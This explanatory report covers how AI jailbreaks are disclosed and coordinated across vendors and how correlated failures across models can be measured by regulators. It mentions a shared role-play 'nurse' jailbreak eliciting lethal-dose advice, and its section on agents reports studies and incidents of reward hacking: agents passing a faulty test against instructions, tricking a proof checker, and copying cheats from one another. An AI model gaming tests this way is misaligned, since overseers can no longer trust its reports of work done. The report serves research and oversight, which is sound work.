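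Many companies also give users no way to report a jailbreak. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 27 per cent of policies accepted reports of jailbreaks, while 90 per cent accepted reports of model extraction, which means copying a model through its answers. Google prefers users to report bad answers inside its products. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, tried the reporting buttons and found no way to describe the method used to get an answer. Without that description, an authority could count the complaints but would struggle to match them with complaints to other companies.

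Non-disclosure agreements in bug bounty programmes may also keep apart the reports that an authority would want to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants have to sign such agreements, and Anthropic's terms cover "even resolved" jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally unclear whether someone who has reported a jailbreak to one company may then warn a second. But Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies.

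Reporting a flaw to many organisations is tedious. Reporting one to a dozen could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most of the forms ask for the model's name but have no fixed field for its version or for how the user accessed it. The paper also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

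### Giving each jailbreak a number

If every company that encountered the nurse script cited the same ID for it, an authority could match their reports without reading any prompts. Software security has used such IDs for decades through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which assigns one to each publicly known flaw. Companies and security teams then use that ID in their own notices.

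Jailbreaks fit the CVE system badly. As NVIDIA explains, a CVE ID is for a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbroken assistant that tells a user a lethal dose has leaked no data and is still running. NVIDIA argues that models usually shouldn't be given IDs, because the real vulnerabilities are in the software around them. That is true of many AI flaws, but a jailbreak that works on eight companies' services is hard to blame on any one company's software. According to CVE Board minutes, a working group drafting guidance on AI flaws took much the same view as NVIDIA, although its draft covers prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads).

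Other numbering schemes accept jailbreaks more readily. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) announced that its 2026 release added 277 reports, some of them from jailbreak scans. One entry, AVID-2026-R0059, is labelled "Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak", so a public identifier for a shared jailbreak already exists. But California's reporting form, for instance, has no field for such an identifier.

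Each number also has to identify a single jailbreak. CERT/CC gave both of the 2025 jailbreaks the same main number, VU#667211, and distinguished them only by a suffix in the companies' entries. If A and B each cited only the main number, an official couldn't tell whether they had met the same jailbreak.

Somebody must also decide when a reworded prompt counts as a new jailbreak. If forum users changed the nurse to a pharmacist, a strict scheme would give the new version its own number, hiding its connection to the original. A looser scheme might put every role-play under one number, which would then no longer show that two prompts were closely related. One workable rule might be to keep the old number whenever a fix for the original usually stops the variant too. Applying that rule would require testing the variants as well as collecting reports.

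The word "universal" can also mislead, because its meaning varies. Security researchers mostly call a jailbreak universal if it works on many kinds of forbidden request, even if it works on only one company's model. Longpre and colleagues use "universal flaws" to mean flaws that can affect many systems at once. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published for cybersecurity jailbreaks measures breadth by the number of tasks a jailbreak unlocks, and doesn't measure how many companies' models it works on. Such a scale would help an authority decide which jailbreak to deal with first, but it wouldn't show that two companies had the same one.

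### A coordinator who tells everyone

In 2025, Longpre and others proposed a way to fix the whole chain of flaw reporting. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced the proposal, a paper with 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields. The proposal called for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI developers with protection for good-faith researchers, and infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected.

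FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is a working attempt at both the standardised report and the infrastructure. A reporter answers at least six questions, and the tool turns the answers into a machine-readable report. If the reporter names a model, the tool suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. At launch, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

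FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for regulators such as the EU AI Office, although some organisations that receive its reports may forward them. It also keeps no central store, so it can't match reports of the same jailbreak that two people submit a month apart. Only an organisation that receives both reports can match them.

CERT/CC could be that organisation. It receives FLARE-AI reports through its existing system, VINCE, and can examine a flaw across platforms, notify the companies and issue a CVE ID or a public note, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. But CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors CERT/CC's notes, announced it would accept vulnerability reports only through a separate platform from 17 November 2026. Two reports of the same jailbreak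 could therefore end up in different systems.

In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the American think tank CNAS proposes that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, take in new jailbreaks, reproduce them, and test them on models from across the industry. Testing is the most valuable part of this plan. If CERT/CC had recorded its own test result for each company in 2025, the six "Unknown" entries would have been a yes or a no, and DeepSeek's view of what counts as a vulnerability would not have mattered. However, foreign developers may be reluctant to cooperate with an intelligence agency that holds working attacks on their products.

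A June 2026 executive order also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, but the clause describing its work refers to scanning for "software vulnerabilities" and distributing patches (Federal Register, 2026). This probably does not cover jailbreaks.

### What companies tell one another

Developers already exchange jailbreaks in private. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, the same month CERT/CC began sending its notifications. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared "jailbreak repositories" and other material, and that this has helped them make their models safer.

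It is hard to judge how well the exchange works. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the exchange was implemented and used. The Forum's later update confirms that sharing happens but gives no count of jailbreaks shared or fixed. The exchange's reach is also limited, because three of the eight companies whose services CERT/CC listed (DeepSeek, Mistral and X) were outside the Forum, which plans a trial with non-members. The agreement focuses on the most serious dangers, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so the nurse script might not qualify.

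Authorities are not yet part of the exchange. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the Forum is still exploring sharing with governments. It argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better than mandatory reports do, and warns that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members would bear that duty, so they have an interest in the argument, but it is plausible. A company has good reason not to test a jailbreak shared by a competitor if it expects to be penalised for admitting that the jailbreak also works on its own model.

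An authority could meet this objection by asking the Forum for less information. Each quarter, the Forum could report how many jailbreaks had worked on more than one member's models, when members first saw each one, and how many remained unfixed, without identifying the slowest member. The authority would then at least know that a shared problem existed, which the members' separate legal reports might never show.

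### Matching reports without spreading the method

Each person who receives a working jailbreak could leak it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason their tool stores nothing. Anthropic's draft scale also accounts for this danger by giving a jailbreak the full score for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A careless disclosure could therefore raise a jailbreak's severity even if the model hadn't changed.

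The risk of sharing a jailbreak depends on who already has it. The nurse script is on public forums, so sending it to every developer at once would tell attackers almost nothing new, while each day's delay would leave more users exposed. A jailbreak that gives expert help with a weapon and is known only to its finder calls for far more caution. In that case, the coordinator might send the full prompt only to companies whose models had failed the coordinator's test.

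Warning companies quickly also doesn't require publishing quickly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for the companies to fix the flaw. In the 2025 case, X was notified 33 days after the first five companies. Notifying it on 6 March would have given it the same 50 days' notice as the others without making anything public sooner.

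The authority seldom needs to see the prompt. Suppose the coordinator gave the nurse script a number, sent the text to A, B and C in confidence, and had each company search its logs. Each company could report to the authority, under that number, when the script first appeared, whether it still worked on the current version of its model, and when the company blocked it. The authority could compare the dates without holding anything an attacker could use. B would have to search its conversations instead of waiting for complaints, and a company that deletes its logs after a few days might not know when the script first appeared.

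An embargo does less for open-weight models. Their developers can release a safer version but can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded, so some of those copies will still be vulnerable when the coordinator publishes its note.

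## Can correlated failures be inferred from separate reports?

Many shared failures, unlike jailbreaks, don't leave behind a prompt that an investigator can try on every model. Suppose five banks use five different AI models to screen loan applications, and all five models misjudge people with irregular incomes. A freelancer whom the first bank wrongly rejects will apply to the other four and be rejected there too. Each bank sees one rejected applicant, and nobody catches the error because the other banks' decisions, which would normally expose it, are also wrong. This is a correlated failure, meaning that the models fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent.

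*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) began the formal study of the problem. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator's ranking or a more accurate one from a vendor, who gives every customer the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

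Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how the rankings err, both firms can rationally choose the vendor and yet hire worse people on average than if both had used their own evaluators. This happens because the firm that chooses second gets the next name on the same list and can't correct the list's mistakes, whereas its own evaluator would give it an independent opinion. A shared algorithm can therefore make decisions worse without any unexpected shock, even if it is more accurate than either firm's evaluator.

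### Why separate failure rates are not enough

Suppose companies A and B test their models on the same 1,000 cases, and each model fails on 100 of them. Both companies report a failure rate of 10 per cent.

| How the failures overlap | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Neither fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same case | 0 | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| Independently | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
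| Always on the same case | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

All three rows produce the same two reports, so the authority can tell only that the models fail together on between 0 and 10 per cent of cases. Better definitions, labels and denominators wouldn't narrow that range, because the reports would still contain only two separate failure rates of 10 per cent.

If the two failure rates are p and q, the general limits are

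max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ share of cases on which both fail ≤ min(p, q)

The Fréchet bounds limit how often two models can fail together, given their separate failure rates. The upper limit is the better model's failure rate, because every joint failure is also a failure of that model. The lower limit is above zero only when the two rates add up to more than 100 per cent. For example, models that fail on 70 and 60 per cent of cases must fail together on at least 30 per cent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of models with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent. Independent errors would coincide on 0.5 per cent of cases, but the true figure could be as high as 5 per cent.

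To close the gap, the authority needs the correlation between the two models' errors, ρ:

share on which both fail = pq + ρ√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]

For A and B, this is 1 per cent plus ρ times 9 per cent, so with a correlation of 0.4, both models would fail on 4.6 per cent of cases. But calculating ρ requires knowing which cases each model failed on.

With three or more models, even the correlation between every pair does not determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose A, B and C each fail on 100 of the 1,000 cases, and each pair fails together on exactly 10. If those are the same 10 cases for every pair, all three models fail on them. If the pairs have no cases in common, the three models never all fail on the same case.

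Pairwise correlations can underestimate how often models all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, while estimates from the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, and some of those problems may have a wrong answer in the key, but the same pattern appeared on a set of programming tasks.

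More detailed reports can narrow the range of possible overlap a little. If all of A's failures concerned medicine and all of B's concerned law, the failures couldn't coincide. But if both companies' failures were medical, the overlap could still be anything from 0 to 100 cases. In normal use, each company's model also receives only its own customers' questions, so the two companies' logs may contain no shared cases on which to compare the models.

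### How often models make the same mistakes

Public leaderboards put the same questions to every model, so researchers can compare the models' answers directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two such leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

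| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if the same company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | Not available |

On both leaderboards, more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for models made by the same company. Buying from a different company therefore protects less against correlated failures than one might expect, and the protection may shrink as models improve.

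These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two excellent models could therefore give identical wrong answers and still rarely fail together. The random baseline also makes the agreement look more striking than it should. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and two models that choose the same plausible wrong answer need not have anything else in common.

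They then simulated a job market with 60 real résumés, 30 real job descriptions and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview anywhere would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. But about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, even when the firms used 20 different models. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the figure overstates the number of mistakes.

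In a second simulation, each firm instead had one place to fill and kept making offers until somebody accepted. Correlation helped some participants and hurt others. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured ones could choose among several offers. An applicant's chances also depended less on how many applications they had time to send. Firms did worse than when they used different models, because they were less likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest.

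Some theorists think the worry is overstated. Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that common objections to it fail and that the rest are not decisive. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, but accept that a variety of algorithms gives decision-makers better information if each is as good as the single one would be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that welfare can fall in one type of hiring market and finds no grave risk there. Despite these arguments, an authority that wants to know whether monoculture is harmless in lending, for example, still has to measure how often lenders' models fail together.

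### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Two models can fail together just because some cases are hard. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases are hard and the rest are easy. A and B each fail independently on half of the hard cases and on none of the easy ones. Each has an overall failure rate of 10 per cent, and they fail together on 50 cases, five times the 10 expected if their failures were independent across all 1,000. The correlation between their failures is 0.44, and it comes entirely from the difficulty of the cases.

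*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author, Nikhil Garg, with the study by Kim and colleagues, tested how much of the apparent monoculture this could explain. It applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty, to data from the same two leaderboards. It used these estimates to predict how often each model should get each question right, then checked whether pairs of models still erred together more than predicted. With all questions treated as equally difficult, most pairs looked strongly correlated, but letting difficulty vary shrank the correlations substantially and made some slightly negative.

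The researchers' next experiment is evidence against that conclusion. They kept the adjustment for difficulty but changed which models were in the data. When they included only OpenAI's models, those models appeared uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training data. The correlation among OpenAI's models emerged as the researchers added other companies' models.

This happens because the method has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample fails a question, the method treats the question as hard and the shared failure as unsurprising. If the sample also includes models that can answer the question, it no longer seems hard, and the failure looks like a weakness shared by the other models. Jo and colleagues got the same result with much simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The failures of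 forty programs of one type seemed unrelated until the comparison included other types.

Jo and colleagues can't say which explanation is right for HELM. Its models may err independently once difficulty is accounted for, or they may all be so alike that the data can't reveal it. The results were clearer in the Hugging Face data, which covers a wider range of models. Those models fell into two groups that matched their developer and model family rather than their skill, so Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture exists. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation. Researchers therefore have to justify their baseline and check whether the result holds under a different one.

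An authority that examines one developer at a time is in the same position as a researcher with only OpenAI's models. If five versions of company A's assistant all give the wrong dose for a drug, the authority can't tell from A's file whether the question is hard or A's training data contains a mistake. It would help to see how companies B and C's assistants answer the same question. If both are right, the fault is probably A's. If both are wrong, the question may be hard, or all three companies may have trained on the same bad source.

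If two models fail together on 5 per cent of cases, the second model won't catch the first's errors in those cases, and the same number of people will be affected whatever the cause or the statistical baseline. But the best remedy depends on the cause. A bank worried about a shared flaw in training data might add a model trained on different data, but if the cases are simply hard, it would do better to send them to a person.

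### Recent results and a possible shortcut

Leading companies' models still share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The average correlation between leading and open-weight models was only 0.07. A company that checks one leading model with another may therefore get a less independent check than an open-weight model would provide, though the open-weight judges were also less accurate.

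Lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models, using their internal activity to infer their verdicts on factual claims. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method of inferring the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Joint failures depended as much on the models' individual error rates as on the correlation, which is another reason an authority should ask for the number of joint failures as well as the correlation.

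The highest figure comes from forecasting and needs some caution. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to predict the outcomes of 568 real events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. These were older models, and forecasting errors also tend to be correlated when events are surprising. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 20 per cent chance and it happens, both are wrong by the same amount. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, so surprise probably doesn't explain all of the correlation between the models.

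All these studies needed questions with known answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which models will fail together from their responses to unrelated prompts. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together. Two texts compress into a smaller joint file when they are constructed in similar ways. They then removed the effect of the responses' length and mix of characters.

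Models whose responses were less alike by this measure also gave the same wrong answers less often on ten separate benchmarks. The association averaged −0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1, after allowing for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks but statistically clear on only four, and it roughly halved with better measures of meaning. Five-model voting panels chosen with this method gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of equally accurate models.

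An authority could use such a score to decide which pairs of models to test first, but the association is too weak to replace testing. The method also requires every model's responses to the same prompts, which incident reports don't contain.

### Failures that spread between agents

Models can also fail together because one copies another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified.

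When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

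Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and every agent could see six neighbours' previous work. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share cheating after three rounds was only 12 per cent.

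The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two small open-weight models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems. The networks contained copies of a single model, so they can't show whether a cheat would pass between different companies' agents.

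Similar things have happened outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how agents at Google DeepMind found a way to trick a proof checker, and the trick then spread through a shared library of accepted proofs. In another 2026 case, OpenAI agents picked up exploits from one another on a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it isn't clear how strongly the exploits spread, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

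Regulators may not be able to predict how a model will behave in a group from how it behaves alone. A developer that tested Vaid's main model by itself could truthfully report a cheating rate of 7 per cent and still miss the danger. Tests of several models on the same problems would miss it too if each model worked alone. Some tests should therefore let agents see one another's graded work, as Vaid recommends. After an incident, investigators would also need to know which shared files or messages each agent had read, and when. If two companies each reported one cheating agent, investigators could use those records to check whether the second agent had copied the first.

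### What an authority would need to collect

The most direct solution is a common set of test items. Every developer, or an evaluator with access to several companies' models, would run the same items and send the authority the result for each one, including any wrong answer the model gave. Total scores would be useless here, as the first table shows. Kim and colleagues point out that benchmarks already put the same questions to many models, and they encourage leaderboard operators to track correlation continuously.

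A test of moderate size can show whether common failures are correlated. If A and B each fail on 10 per cent of 1,000 items, we would expect about 10 joint failures if the failures were independent and about 46 if their correlation were 0.4, a difference that is easy to detect. With 100 items, the expected figures would be about 1 and 5, and chance variation could make them hard to distinguish. Correlation between rare failures is harder to detect. If each model fails on one case in 1,000, a test of 1,000 items would produce about one failure per model and reveal almost nothing about overlap. The authority could choose items that models are likely to fail, but the results would then no longer show how often joint failures happen in ordinary use.

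The choice of items and models would also affect the answer. Jo and colleagues recommend a diverse sample of both, so the authority should include models from many developers, even those it doesn't regulate. It should also avoid relying on multiple-choice questions. Chen gave the same models 79 science questions in two forms. There were 10 questions that every model got wrong when the models had to write their own answers, but none in multiple-choice form, probably because some model will usually guess right when it can see the options. The items would have to stay secret, or developers could train on them.

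Sometimes the authority won't know the right answers either. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution using pairs of statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error, and the authority can tell this without knowing which statement is true. But if both models accept only the false statement, the authority can't distinguish them from two models that are right. The check therefore gives only a minimum for shared errors, which can be close to zero for models that seldom contradict themselves.

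To find out what happens to real people, which test items can't show, an authority needs shared case identifiers that let it recognise the same person or event in several companies' records. In the example of the five banks, an independent body could turn each applicant's tax number into a code that is the same at every bank, and each bank would report the code with its decision. If each bank rejected 30 per cent of applicants independently, only about 0.24 per cent of those who applied to all five would be rejected everywhere. The true figure would certainly be higher, because some people are bad risks whom every bank should turn down. Officials would have to review a sample of the files to find out how many of these shared rejections were mistakes, since a bank never learns whether somebody it rejected would have repaid the loan.

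These linked records would be sensitive because they would show who had been refused credit and how often. An authority could limit the risk by linking only a random sample and deleting the codes afterwards. It could also send the same invented applications to every bank, which would avoid the privacy problem but might miss failures affecting types of applicants it hadn't thought to include.

The third kind of data is a register of which products rest on which model. Earlier examples have shown how one model can lie behind twenty hiring tools, and how reports that name a shared component can expose its faults. A register would also help an authority judge how many independent opinions a market really contains. If N models have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

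N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 between copies of the same small model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, which would make ten of them worth about 2.2. The questions concerned popular misconceptions, on which models may be unusually likely to err together, so the numbers could be better for hiring or lending. Begin and colleagues suggest that prediction markets consider disclosing which models their traders use.

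The register should also cover shared training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows why, using the example of a small group of qualified people who happen to be missing from a dataset. If one person in 1,000 belongs to the group, a random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them. Every model trained on that dataset could then reject the whole group and still be right about almost everybody else.

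Companies may not know everything their models have in common, or may not want to disclose it, so the authority should check the register against the test results. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the HELM questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An authority that found such a pair could ask both companies what their models share.
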